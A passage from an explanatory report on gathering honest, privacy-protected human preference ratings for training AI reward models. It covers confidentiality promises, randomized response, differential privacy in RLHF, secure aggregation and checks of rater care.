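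Retaliation is hard to prove when a platform stops offering someone work, because a single rater can't tell punishment from a quiet month. A custodian can look for it by comparing groups of raters. Suppose 400 raters chose A on the monitoring question and 400 chose B, and the company later invites back 60% of the first group and 72% of the second. The gap of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The custodian should then check whether the gap remains among raters who worked equally carefully.

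Workers can also keep their own records of how collectors behave. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025) traces the history of a project that lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk review the people who hire them. The project began as software and grew into a workers' organisation. Such reviews let raters hear about a collector from people it isn't paying to reassure them, though they don't prove that the collector keeps its promises.

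### What promises of confidentiality do

Survey researchers have tested promises of confidentiality since the 1970s. Most of their experiments varied the wording of an invitation and counted how many people took part, so they show more about whether people withhold answers than about whether they give false ones.

In an early test published in 1978, the American survey researcher Eleanor Singer varied how strongly interviewers promised confidentiality, how much they revealed about the questions, and whether they asked for a signature. The promise did not significantly affect whether people took part, but asking for a signature led some to decline. People who got an absolute promise skipped fewer of the sensitive questions. None of the three changes had a large or consistent effect on the quality of the answers.

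A strong promise of confidentiality can also alarm people. *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* ("The influence of privacy assurances on willingness to take part in surveys"; Hippler, Schwarz and Singer, 1990) describes a March 1988 experiment in which 159 students in Mannheim were invited to join a study of student life. Some invitations didn't mention confidentiality, some promised anonymity in one sentence, and some added details of the law and a data-protection leaflet. Fewer students agreed to take part as the promise got stronger.

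Another experiment, with 48 students in March 1990, showed why. Those who got the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions, and thought it more likely that their data would fall into the wrong hands. They seem to have reasoned that nobody would promise so much protection for a harmless survey. The one-sentence promise did not have this effect.

The same researchers had also tested the general public, writing to 198 residents of Viernheim in June 1988. Among those they could reach, 41.9% of people who got no promise agreed to take part, against 22.2% of those who got the full promise. The gap was smaller for returned questionnaires, which came from 16 of the 62 people who got no promise and 12 of the 63 who got the full one. The paper calls this smaller difference marginally significant, but these counts give a p-value of about 0.36, so chance could easily explain it.

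All three surveys had harmless topics. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) combined the experiments available by then and found no general benefit from stronger promises, though promises improved response slightly when the questions were sensitive.

*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* (Couper, Singer and colleagues, 2010) describes a later mail experiment that separated the chance of exposure from the harm it might do. The researchers sent 8,000 Americans questionnaires about sex, money, work or leisure. Some letters gave invented odds that someone would link the person's name to their answers, and some of those also listed possible consequences, such as a partner discovering an affair. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards.

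| What the letter said about exposure | Share who returned the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6% |
| One in a million, no harms listed | 29.9% |
| One in a million, harms listed | 28.7% |
| One in ten, no harms listed | 31.9% |
| One in ten, harms listed | 24.0% |

The stated odds alone had no significant effect, but listing harms lowered the return rate. The topic had a larger effect than either, with about 41% of people returning the questionnaire on leisure and 18% the one on money. In a related online experiment, answering questions about privacy first made people less willing to take part in the surveys described to them.

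A precise claim such as "the risk is below 0.1%" therefore probably won't reassure anyone. Collectors also have an incentive to keep quiet about harms. A collector that knows of a serious risk has to disclose it even if fewer people take part as a result, but it is better to remove the risk first.

More recent results are mixed. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a 2023 review, includes one trial with 25,000 people in which a promise of confidentiality multiplied the odds of a reply by 1.33, which would raise a 30% response rate to about 36%. In *Communicating disclosure risk in informed consent statements*, the exact wording of a confidentiality promise made little difference to people's stated willingness to take part.

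van Erkel, Hopmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Consent Form Design Under GDPR*, invited 7,943 members of a Belgian survey panel and varied the consent form. A 170-word version taught people slightly more about their rights than a 355-word version, with 2.44 correct answers out of five instead of 2.24. Putting the legal references behind a link, instead of in the text, raised the share who dropped out from 2.2% to 3.4%. None of the changes affected privacy concerns. More than 95% agreed under every version, though, and these were people who had already chosen to join a panel, so the experiment is a weak guide to distrustful raters.

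It seems sensible to say little about confidentiality before a harmless question, such as one about tides, and to describe the protections briefly before a question that raters already consider risky. Raters who know that the platform captures their screens won't get the idea of surveillance from a confidentiality leaflet, but they have no reason to believe the leaflet unless something about the arrangement has changed.

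### Anonymity and questions without an interviewer

People generally disclose more when they fill in a form themselves than when they talk to an interviewer, and some studies find that anonymity adds to this. Most raters already work alone at a screen, so they have much of the benefit of answering without an interviewer. They can lose it if a reviewer joins by video or the software records the screen.

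The veterans survey by Murdoch and colleagues, which asked about sexual assault, combat and mental health, compared three levels of anonymity. One group's questionnaires carried a visible identification number. A second group's had the number only on the envelope, which staff separated from the answers on arrival. A third group returned the questionnaire in an unmarked envelope and sent a separate postcard to show that they had replied. The response rates were 56.0%, 63.3% and 62.3%, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

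Disclosure was highest at the middle level of privacy. In the envelope group, which had that level, 33.3% reported sexual abuse, and the lowest share in any group was 13.6%. With only 60 to 70 replies per group, these percentages are imprecise. The researchers suggest that privacy may change who replies as well as how honest they are. A collector that sees more votes for A after introducing anonymous accounts can't assume that the same raters have become more candid.

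### Honesty pledges

People taking a pledge promise honesty or care before they begin. *Frequency of Internet Use and Cancer Information Seeking Among U.S. Adults* describes a version used in a 2024 US health survey. Respondents were told that their answers could affect health policy, then asked whether they were willing to think carefully and be accurate.

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, by Zickfeld and colleagues, reports the largest test of honesty oaths. In it, 21,506 people in the UK and the US played a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Experts did poorly at predicting which oaths would work best.

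The evidence from surveys is less clear. *Respondent commitment* compared answers to a German employment survey with official records and found promising effects, particularly among people who accepted the commitment. Those people may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the fair comparison is between everyone who was asked to commit and everyone who wasn't.

Players in the tax game lied to make money, whereas a frightened rater lies to avoid harm. A pledge makes lying feel worse but doesn't make honesty safer. If it makes a lie feel as bad as losing 10 cents, it can outweigh an expected harm equal to losing 8 cents, but not 40. If the collector presses raters to promise honesty while the danger remains, it is also asking them to bear a risk it could have removed. The collector should therefore use a pledge only after the other protections are in place, if at all.

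### A say over how the ratings are used

Anonymity doesn't help raters who object to the purpose of the work. The collector can instead ask for consent by project, telling raters the purpose before each batch and letting them decline without losing other work. *Asking for Panel Consent in Web Surveys* suggests that making people choose yes or no may lead both those who agree and those who refuse to think about the decision, which a pre-ticked box doesn't require.

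Raters can also refuse topics, such as weapons or layoffs. Refusing to judge answers about trade unions, for example, reveals something about the rater to the collector, so the custodian should keep the list of refused topics and filter the tasks.

Refusing work alone gives a rater little power if the only alternative is no income. A collective agreement can set terms for everyone and provide a way to enforce them. In 2024, for example, Google Help contractors won a ban on keystroke monitoring. An agreement could similarly limit how raters' answers are used and prohibit retaliation. But many raters are freelancers spread over several countries with no recognised union, and a union's position may not match each member's.

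TechEquity (2025) argues that workers have shown they can steer technology to benefit more people. None of the experiments above tested whether giving raters a say over how their work is used also makes their ratings more honest. It might, because a rater who can refuse an objectionable project no longer needs to sabotage it, and one who accepts has less reason to mislead the collector. The bargaining experiments by Treiman and colleagues support part of this argument, since people changed their choices when they knew what those choices would train.

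The main objection to letting raters decline a project is that it changes who takes part. Suppose 40% of the 700 raters who prefer A and 10% of the 300 who prefer B decline the monitoring project. If the rest answer honestly, A gets 420 votes out of 690, or 61%, instead of the true 70%. If everyone had stayed and the same 40% of A's supporters had voted for B, A would have got 42%. Refusal distorts the result less here, and the collector can at least count the 310 people who left.

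Organised groups can skew a sample too. Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in nine countries, lets data workers choose and investigate their own questions. According to its *Methodology* page, it pays them for all their hours and selects people who already belong to unions, works councils or similar groups. Such a sample is useful for learning what terms raters want, but poor for estimating how many raters prefer a given answer.

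Denying raters a choice can also bias the sample, because the most worried people may never sign up. In *Increasing personal data contributions*, Ackfeld, Rohloff and Rzepka (2021) describe how biased data affects online learning. If women on a technology course share less data than men, the platform will keep adapting to men.

A collector can run a randomized test to measure the effect of letting raters decline. All raters first complete the same harmless comparisons. A random half are then told that they may decline the monitoring project without penalty, while the other half get the usual terms. The earlier answers show whether the raters who decline differ from those who stay, at least on harmless questions. If A's share is higher in the group with a choice, even though some of A's supporters have probably left, greater candour is a plausible reason. If A's share is lower, the collector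 still has to find out whether A's supporters left or whether the usual terms had been pushing raters towards A.

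## Hiding each answer from the collector

Pseudonyms, custodians and deletion dates all leave a rater's true answer on someone's computer. Randomized response avoids this by randomly changing some answers before the collector receives them. The collector knows how often answers are changed, so it can still estimate how many raters prefer each output, but it can't be sure what any one rater chose.

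### Warner's spinner

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed the method for survey questions that people tend to refuse or answer falsely. Each person belongs to either group A or group B, and the interviewer gives them a spinner that lands on "A" with a known probability and on "B" the rest of the time. The person spins it out of sight and says only whether it landed on their own group. A "yes" could come from a member of A whose spinner landed on A or a member of B whose spinner landed on B. In another version, the spinner lands on "true" or "false", and the person makes a true or false statement about their group to match. The statistics are the same, though Warner thought the two versions might feel quite different to the person answering.

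The true-or-false version suits comparisons. The rater chooses an output, and a randomizer passes on the choice with probability p and swaps it otherwise. In the workplace-monitoring example, 700 raters prefer A and 300 prefer B. If p is 73.1%, about 512 of A's supporters and 81 of B's end up with a report of A, so A gets 59.2% of the reports. The collector then corrects for the swaps:

estimated share = (reported share − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

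This gives (0.592 − 0.269) / 0.462, or 70%. If p were one half, the reports would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

A die can replace the spinner. A rater who swaps on a one and tells the truth otherwise has a p of 5/6. Raters can also use a fact the collector doesn't know. DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a doping survey in which participants whose mothers were born between January and April answered "yes" whatever the truth was. The researchers didn't know the mothers' birthdays, but they knew how common births are in those months, so they could work out the share who had doped.

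That survey needed to disguise only "yes" answers, because "no" wasn't embarrassing. Raters comparing outputs may fear giving either answer, so swapping answers in both directions is safer. A platform that checks identity documents knows its raters' birthdays, so each rater has to use someone else's.

### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy puts a number on this protection. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, apply the standard definition to preference labels. A randomizer has privacy level ε if no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other, where e is about 2.718. When the randomizer swaps answers, that ratio is p / (1 − p), so the highest chance of a true report that the definition allows is

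p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 this is 73.1%, the figure in the example. The definition also limits how much an observer can learn from one report. Someone who is 70% sure that a rater prefers A becomes 86% sure after seeing a report of A, and 46% sure after a report of B. At ε = 3, a report of B would lower the 70% to 10%, so the rater could deny preferring B much less plausibly.

Local differential privacy randomizes each answer before the collector sees it. Under central differential privacy, the collector holds the true answers and adds randomness to what it releases, such as a published total or a trained model. This protects raters from people who study the release, but not from the collector.

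### How many more raters it takes

Swapping makes the estimate noisier. With n raters and a reported share of λ, its variance is λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²). The table applies this to the example, assuming everyone answers honestly.

| Privacy level (ε) | Reports that are true | A's reported share | Margin of error with 1,000 raters | Raters needed to match 1,000 direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
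| 0.5 | 62.2% | 54.9% | ±12.6 points | 19,700 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 59.2% | ±6.6 points | 5,400 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 65.2% | ±3.9 points | 1,900 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 68.1% | ±3.2 points | 1,300 |
| No swapping | 100% | 70% | ±2.8 points | 1,000 |

At ε = 1 the collector needs about 5.4 times as many raters, and at ε = 3 about 1.3 times as many. The extra raters can be worthwhile if people lie when asked directly. With 1,000 raters and ε = 1, randomized response has a smaller typical error than direct questioning if more than about 4% of A's supporters would lie to a direct question.

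Warner made similar comparisons. Suppose 60% of 1,000 people belong to group A and a tenth of those members deny it when asked directly. With p = 0.7, the randomized method has 40% of the direct question's mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and noise. With p = 0.6 it has 162%, which falls to 84% if the sample is doubled, because a larger sample reduces noise but not the direct question's bias.

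These figures are correct only if the randomizer makes everyone honest. The formula corrects only for the swaps, so if 40% of A's supporters still enter B, the estimate is 42%, the same as with a direct question.

Raters may well lie anyway, because the randomizer doesn't remove their reason to. Say a rater expects 40 cents of harm whenever the company records a vote for A. At ε = 1, the company records a vote for A 73.1% of the time if the rater chooses A and 26.9% of the time if the rater chooses B. Lying therefore saves an A supporter 46.2% of the 40 cents, or about 18 cents. At ε = 3, it saves about 36 cents. B's supporters had nothing to fear from a direct question, but at ε = 1 they now face about 11 cents of expected harm because the randomizer might swap their votes. An employer who understands the method has less reason to punish anyone over a single report, but raters can't count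 on that.

### Who runs the randomizer

If the collector's own web page does the swapping, raters who distrust the collector have to trust its code. A platform that captures raters' screens may also record the true choice before the swap. A custodian or a worker organisation could supply the software instead, and publish the code so that others can check that only the swapped answer leaves the device.

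A rater who rolls a die at home doesn't have to trust any software, but can ignore the result. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, by Weng, He and Zhou (2025), helps show why this matters. It compares labels corrupted before the random swap that hides the answer with labels corrupted after it. If a fraction α of labels is corrupted before the swap, the part of the error that more data can't remove grows in proportion to α. If the same fraction is corrupted after the swap, that part grows in proportion to α × (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1), which is 2.16 times as much at ε = 1.

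Suppose a fifth of the raters in each camp want B recorded whatever they think. If they enter B into software that then swaps some answers, the estimate for A falls from 70% to 56%. If they ignore their dice and report B, A's reported share falls to 47.4%, which the correction turns into an estimate of 44%. Software therefore limits the damage from uncooperative raters better, but suspicious raters can trust dice more easily. The collector has to decide whether uncooperativeness or suspicion is the worse problem among its own raters.

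### Many ratings from one person

Professional raters answer hundreds of questions, and the protection weakens with each one. Under the basic rule in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026), the privacy levels of successive releases add up, so eleven comparisons at ε = 1 have a combined level of 11. If all eleven concern employers and the rater always takes the same side, the majority of the reports will show that side 95% of the time.

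Repeating one comparison has the same effect if the randomizer makes a new draw each time, so a self-consistency check, in which the rater sees an item twice, doubles the privacy loss. Software can avoid much of this loss by using a single draw to decide whether to keep or swap both answers. The collector then learns whether the two answers agreed, but is no more certain what they were.

To keep a person's total privacy loss at ε over m ratings, the randomizer must protect each rating at ε/m. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error then grows with the square root of m when m is large, even though extra ratings would normally reduce it. In the example, the margin of error is 6.6 points with 1,000 raters, one comparison each and a total of ε = 1. If each person rates 20 such comparisons under the same total,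 only 51.2% of reports are true, and the margin on A's average share rises to about 28 points.

Asking many people one sensitive question each is much better than asking a few people many. The collector should also tell raters the total privacy loss across all their ratings, since "ε = 1" for a single rating means little to someone who will submit 500.

### Prompts and comments

Swapping the label doesn't hide the text around it. Cho and Sun give the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and is thinking of changing medication. The prompt doesn't include a name, but a colleague could probably guess who wrote it. Randomizing which answer this person preferred would protect only the least sensitive part of the record.

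Methods that protect only the label are suitable when the collector supplies the prompts, but not when users rate answers to their own questions. Written comments can also reveal what a rater chose. If a rater writes "A is right, my manager does exactly this", the collector knows the choice even if the randomizer changes the recorded vote. A collector using randomized response should drop the comment box on sensitive items, or have a custodian release categorized comments separately from the votes.

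### Training a reward model on swapped labels

A collector that trains on swapped labels as if they were true will underestimate how strongly people prefer one answer. If 59.2% of reports favor A, the best-fitting score gap is 0.37 instead of 0.85. In the simplified two-answer model used earlier, the trained system would then give answer A 82% of the time instead of 97%.

The remedy is to build the swap into the formula. Wu and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry model for the true preference and calculate the chance of each report from it:

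P(report A) = p × P(A preferred to B) + (1 − p) × P(B preferred to A)

Training then fits the scores to maximize the probability of the reports rather than the choices. In the example, this brings the gap back to 0.85, but the labels still contain less information than true ones. By Wu and colleagues' formula, n labels that may have been swapped contain about as much information as (2p − 1)² × n true labels, so 10,000 labels at ε = 1 are equivalent to roughly 2,100 true ones.

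Researchers had doubted that this simple approach was good enough, and some designed training formulas to remove the bias. Weng and colleagues prove that the ordinary likelihood, adjusted for the swaps, achieves a near-optimal rate of learning. Wu and colleagues prove that, under strong privacy, the gap between their method's policy and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1 / ((e^ε − 1)² × n), and that no method using locally randomized labels can improve on this rate. Both results assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences and that the reward model can represent the true scores. Neither proof covers raters who change their answers because of the randomizer.

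Wu and colleagues also tested their method on a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, using 38,821 training comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. The table gives each model's win rate on held-out comparisons.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference training | 53.8% |
| Swapped labels, ε = 0.1 | 53.0% |
| Swapped labels, ε = 0.5 | 55.4% |
| Swapped labels, ε = 2 | 60.7% |
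| True labels, by a different method | 70.4% |

Training at ε = 0.1 produced no improvement. The 1.6-point gain at ε = 0.5 could be chance, since each win rate has a margin of error of about two points on the 2,313 held-out comparisons. The improvement at ε = 2 is more convincing. The gap between the last row and the others can't be attributed to privacy alone, because the last model used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers suggest that their method's deliberately cautious scoring also lowered its win rate.

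### Methods that protect only against outsiders

Several recent methods with "private" in their names let the collector see every true answer. They protect raters from people who later examine the trained model, which matters if the model is public, but this shouldn't reassure a rater who distrusts the collector.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes PrivDPO, a method that protects the label from someone who can see the trained model and its intermediate versions. In DPO, each comparison pushes the model towards the preferred answer with a strength, ψ, between 0 and 1. Reversing the label changes the strength to ψ − 1, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. At ε = 1, PrivDPO replaces ψ with ψ + 0.58 in 73.1% of cases and with ψ − 1.58 in the rest. Individual pushes are misleading, but they average out to ψ.

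With Anthropic's dataset and the model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PrivDPO ranked the preferred answer higher in 63.6% of test comparisons at ε = 1, compared with 60.3% for training on swapped labels and 64.8% for training without privacy. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO scored 59.4% and training on swapped labels scored 58.6%. However, the training on swapped labels did not correct for the swaps, so these results do not compare PrivDPO with the corrected methods of Wu and Weng.

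PrivDPO's updates don't require the true label. If the rater's device swaps labels at random before reporting them, the trainer can take p / (2p − 1) times the push for the reported choice and subtract (1 − p) / (2p − 1) times the push for the opposite choice. This produces the same two values as PrivDPO, with the same probabilities, so a collector could expect similar accuracy without ever holding the true choices. The collector would also have to avoid leaking them in other ways. For example, developers often begin by training a model on the preferred answers alone, which requires knowing which ones they are. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training on both answers equally at this stage.

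Zhang and colleagues protect everything one person contributes, which is closer to what a regular rater needs. However, their method also starts from true labels. At each training step, it averages the adjustments computed from each person's ratings, leaves out unusual people and adds noise to the result. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 simulated users contributing 50 ratings each and GPT-4 as the judge. At ε = 3, every private method lost to the starting model more often than it won. At ε = 8, their method won 63% of the time with one small model, up from 39%. But ε = 8 lets the odds on a person's answers shift almost 3,000-fold, so the formal guarantee is weak.

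Cho and Sun's method protects the prompt, both answers and the label together. They add noise while training the reward model, then use it to pick the best of several answers from an unmodified language model. Picking answers doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because this step doesn't use the ratings. With 32,000 training comparisons, the reward model picked the preferred answer 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two other methods, which add noise while training the language model, scored 52% to 53%, though on a different measure. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so someone who contributes many conversations has less protection.

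### Collecting only totals

Secure aggregation lets a collector learn a total without seeing the numbers that make it up. In a simple version, each pair of raters' devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its vote and the other subtracts. Suppose three raters vote 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means A, and their devices keep only the last two digits of each result. The secret numbers are 37 for the first and second raters, 52 for the first and third, and 81 for the second and third.

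- The first device sends 1 + 37 + 52 = 90.
- The second sends 0 − 37 + 81 = 44.
- The third sends 1 − 52 − 81 = −132, which becomes 68.

Each number looks random, but they add up to 202, and the last two digits, 02, give the correct count of votes for A. This count is exact, so the collector needs no extra raters. Real systems also need a way to recover when a device drops out, because its secret numbers would otherwise not cancel.

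As with published totals, a unanimous result would still reveal every vote. A dishonest collector could also put one real rater in a group with 99 of its own accounts, then subtract those accounts' votes from the total. So raters need someone independent to check who is in each group. Raters' devices can also add a little randomness to their votes, so that the total doesn't reveal for certain how anyone voted.

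Vote totals are enough to train a reward model if many people judge the same pair of answers, because the Bradley-Terry calculation needs only the number of votes for each answer. But most preference datasets have only one or a few ratings per pair, and a total from one rating reveals that rater's choice. When ratings are this sparse, each rater's device can calculate how that rater's choices would adjust the reward model, and the collector can securely add up the adjustments.

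*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (Apple, 2025) describes a working system for on-device collection that deals with a similar problem, though it doesn't collect ratings. To learn which prompts people type into Genmoji, its custom emoji tool, Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text. A device may send the true answer or a random one, with no IP address or account identifier attached. Apple says it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

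For longer texts such as emails, Apple writes artificial messages and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices. Each device compares these with a sample of the user's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal of which artificial message is closest. Apple learns which artificial messages match most often, while the emails stay on the device. Only users who have agreed to share device analytics take part, and Apple (2025) explains how to turn this off.

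A chatbot developer could adapt the idea for its feedback buttons. When a user dislikes a conversation, the app could report which of several artificial conversations most resembles it, rather than uploading the conversation itself. The developer might learn that people dislike the answers about medication, for example, without receiving anyone's medical history, but it would lose the details of what went wrong in each case. Users would still have to trust software written by the company. Apple's description gives no value for ε, so readers can't work out how much a single signal reveals.

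### Whether people become more honest

Warner expected people to cooperate more when an answer reveals less, but called this "primarily an empirical question". The experiments on reward models can't test this, because the researchers swapped labels in existing datasets without the original raters' knowledge. The best evidence comes from surveys in which researchers could check the answers.

In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure and compared the results with the official count. Direct questions substantially understated the vote against the measure. Randomized response and a list experiment both came much closer to the official count.

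In a list experiment, people in one group each say how many of several harmless statements they agree with, while people in another group do the same for a list that also includes the sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.8, about 70% agree with the sensitive one. Nobody says which statements they agree with, though anyone in the second group who agrees with all or none of them reveals their answer to the sensitive one. Even with 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 13 points. The method also gives no individual labels, so it is more useful for checking whether direct ratings are distorted than for training a model.

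In *More Is Not Always Better* (2018), however, two common forms of randomized response did not reduce false answers compared with a direct question. Höglinger and Jann had 6,505 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk play dice games in which they could cheat for money, then asked them whether they had cheated and compared their answers with what they had done.

They also tested the crosswise method, which needs no spinner. The person reads a sensitive statement and a harmless one, such as "my mother was born between January and March", and says only whether their answers to the two are the same. If a quarter of mothers were born in those months, the privacy level is about 1.1. More cheats admitted cheating under this method, but more honest players also appeared to be cheats, and overall it did no better than asking directly.

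In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) had found the same fault by asking about things almost nobody has experienced. The crosswise method still produced a noticeable share of apparent admissions. Careless answers are one possible cause. If nobody has done something but a fifth of people answer at random, the formula gives an estimate of 10%. Researchers who assume that a higher figure is more honest would count the inflated estimate as a success.

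Ratings are easy to misread in the same way. If A gets 42% under direct questioning and 48% under the crosswise method, some raters may have become more candid. But it may also be that more raters misunderstood the instructions and answered at random, which pulls any result towards 50%.

Randomized response can also make people more guarded. *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which some people worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission. The method often produced lower estimates than direct questions did. Some estimates were even negative, which happens only when people ignore the instructions or chance plays a large part. B's supporters in the monitoring example have the same worry, since the randomizer will record more than a quarter of them as critics of their employers.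 At ε = 1, a reported share for A well below 26.9% would be a clear sign that raters are overriding the randomizer.

Raters also have to understand the protection before it can reassure them. *"I Need a Better Description"* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) surveyed 2,424 people about differential privacy. Respondents cared about the kinds of leak it prevents and were more willing to share data when those leaks were less likely. But the descriptions companies and the press use gave them haphazard expectations, some of which were wrong for the system in question. A collector that advertises "differential privacy" without saying whether it receives the true answers could mislead raters in the same way.

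Giving raters the numbers is clearer: "If 100 people choose A, we will receive about 73 reports of A and 27 of B, and we can't tell which reports are true." The collector can then ask a test question, such as whether a report of A proves that the rater chose A, and count how many raters get it right.

The collector can test whether randomization makes its own raters more honest by rerunning the earlier pilot, this time comparing direct and randomized versions of the questions instead of two collectors. If the corrected result on tides falls towards 50%, the randomizer has probably confused people. At ε = 1, telling 70% from 60% takes about 1,080 people in each group, compared with 350 when both groups answer directly.

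## Checking care without punishing disagreement

Randomized response and the other protections make honesty safer, but they don't give raters a reason to read the two outputs instead of clicking at random. The collector therefore needs to measure how carefully they read without treating an unpopular opinion as a mistake, because raters who lose work over their opinions will learn to hide them.

The collector can't check whether raters were careful just by training the model and seeing how well it turns out. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on it. With 10% of the labels swapped, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers.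 Developers also pool the work of many raters, so a poor result wouldn't show who had been careless.

### Comparing raters with an expert

In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, a rater with a care level (η) of 0.8 who sees 100 items judges 80 properly and guesses on 20, and about 10 of the guesses match what the rater would have said after judging properly. The model assumes the same care level for easy and hard items. It also assumes that guesses are evenly split, so it doesn't describe a rater who always picks the left option.

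The usual way to check a rater is to have an expert judge some of the same items and count how often the two agree. If a careful rater would choose A with probability p and the expert chooses A with probability q, then

chance of agreement = 1/2 + 2η × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

Suppose the rater and the expert both come from a population that splits 70–30. They agree 58% of the time if the rater is fully careful and 56.4% if η is 0.8. Telling these two rates apart takes about 10,000 inspected items if the collector accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. On questions where 95% of people prefer the same answer, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 190 items are enough.

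Liu, Wang and colleagues used four public preference datasets to calculate the fewest items that any form of expert review would need to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one with reasonable reliability. Even assuming an ideal reviewer who knows what share of people prefer each answer, three of the datasets required roughly 100 to 500 items. The fourth, Skywork, required far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. For a rater who does 1,000 items a week, a weekly review could mean inspecting several hundred of them. A company that can afford this could pay the experts to do the rating instead, though it would then have to check the experts.

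Worse, expert review can penalize careful raters who disagree with the company. Suppose the expert picks the employer-friendly answer on 90% of workplace questions, while a rater sincerely picks the critical one on 90%. If the rater answers carefully, they agree 18% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time if the rater clicked at random, and 90% if the rater always chose the employer-friendly answer. A bonus for agreement would therefore pay this rater least for honest work. The GlobalLogic worker who had to reach 97% accuracy on partly subjective tasks faced a similar incentive.

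### Asking the same question twice

A self-consistency check shows a rater some items twice and counts how often the two answers match. It doesn't need an expert, and raters can score well with any opinion as long as they give it both times.

Even careful people sometimes change their minds. Liu, Wang and colleagues allow for this with a number δ (delta), the chance that a careful rater answers a repeated item as if guessing. Half of those guesses match the earlier answer by luck, so two careful answers match with probability 1 − δ/2. Careless answers match half the time. Combining the two gives

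chance of a match = η × (1 − δ/2) + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater matches on 95% of repeats, and a rater with η = 0.8 matches on 86%. The formula assumes that a rater is either careful both times they rate an item or careless both times. If raters instead decide afresh each time, the figure for η = 0.8 falls to about 79%, which makes carelessness easier to spot.

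If the collector repeats 100 items and flags anyone with fewer than 92 matches, it will wrongly flag about 6% of fully careful raters and miss about 5% of those with η = 0.8. With 20 repeats and a minimum of 18 matches, it will wrongly flag about 8% of fully careful raters and miss 45% of those with η = 0.8. For a rater who does 1,000 items a week, 100 repeats add a tenth to the workload, and the collector should pay for the extra work.

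A 6% error rate is too high for automatic punishment. If the collector ran this check weekly, a fully careful rater would have about a 48% chance of being flagged at least once in ten weeks. A flag should instead lead to a second set of 100 repeats. Only about 0.4% of fully careful raters would fail both sets, compared with about 90% of raters with η = 0.8.

These error rates depend on knowing δ. A fully careful rater with δ = 0.28 also matches on 86% of repeats, so the check can't distinguish an unsettled rater from a careless one. In the small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choices only 68% of the time after three days. Nearly all of them would have failed a 92% standard, even if they had all been fully careful.

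The collector can reduce this problem by repeating items that most people find easy, such as the clear and muddled explanations of tides. If a rater gives the same answer both times on 95% of easy items but on only 70% of questions about employers, carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference. The rater may be undecided about those questions, or may have answered honestly the first time and more cautiously the second.

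The repeats should be far enough apart that raters don't remember their answers, and the two outputs should swap sides. Someone who always clicks on the left will choose the same output every time if the outputs stay in place, but never if they swap. Swapping doesn't catch a rater who glances at the outputs and always picks the longer one, because that rater's choices will still match every time.

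### Golden questions and attention checks

Golden questions have known answers, so the collector can use them to catch a rater who follows a simple rule such as "pick the longer one", as long as the rule gives the wrong answer to some of them.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for choosing golden questions. The answer should be nearly certain, because an error on a disputed item is weak evidence of carelessness. The question should also look like the rest of the work, or raters will be careful only when they recognise a test.

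To find such items, they run a trained reward model over the unrated comparisons and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50–50. They suggest that people then review this shortlist. They tested the method with three reward models on six datasets that people had already rated. On most of the datasets, the main model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of items it was most confident about. The other two models also matched human labels closely on the items they were most confident about.

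This human review is essential when raters are afraid. A reward model learns from past ratings, so if earlier raters nearly all gave the safe answer to a comparison about employers, the model will mark that answer as correct with high confidence. Using the comparison as a golden question would then punish the next honest rater. The collector should remove any item on a subject that raters described as risky in interviews, even when the model's confidence is high.

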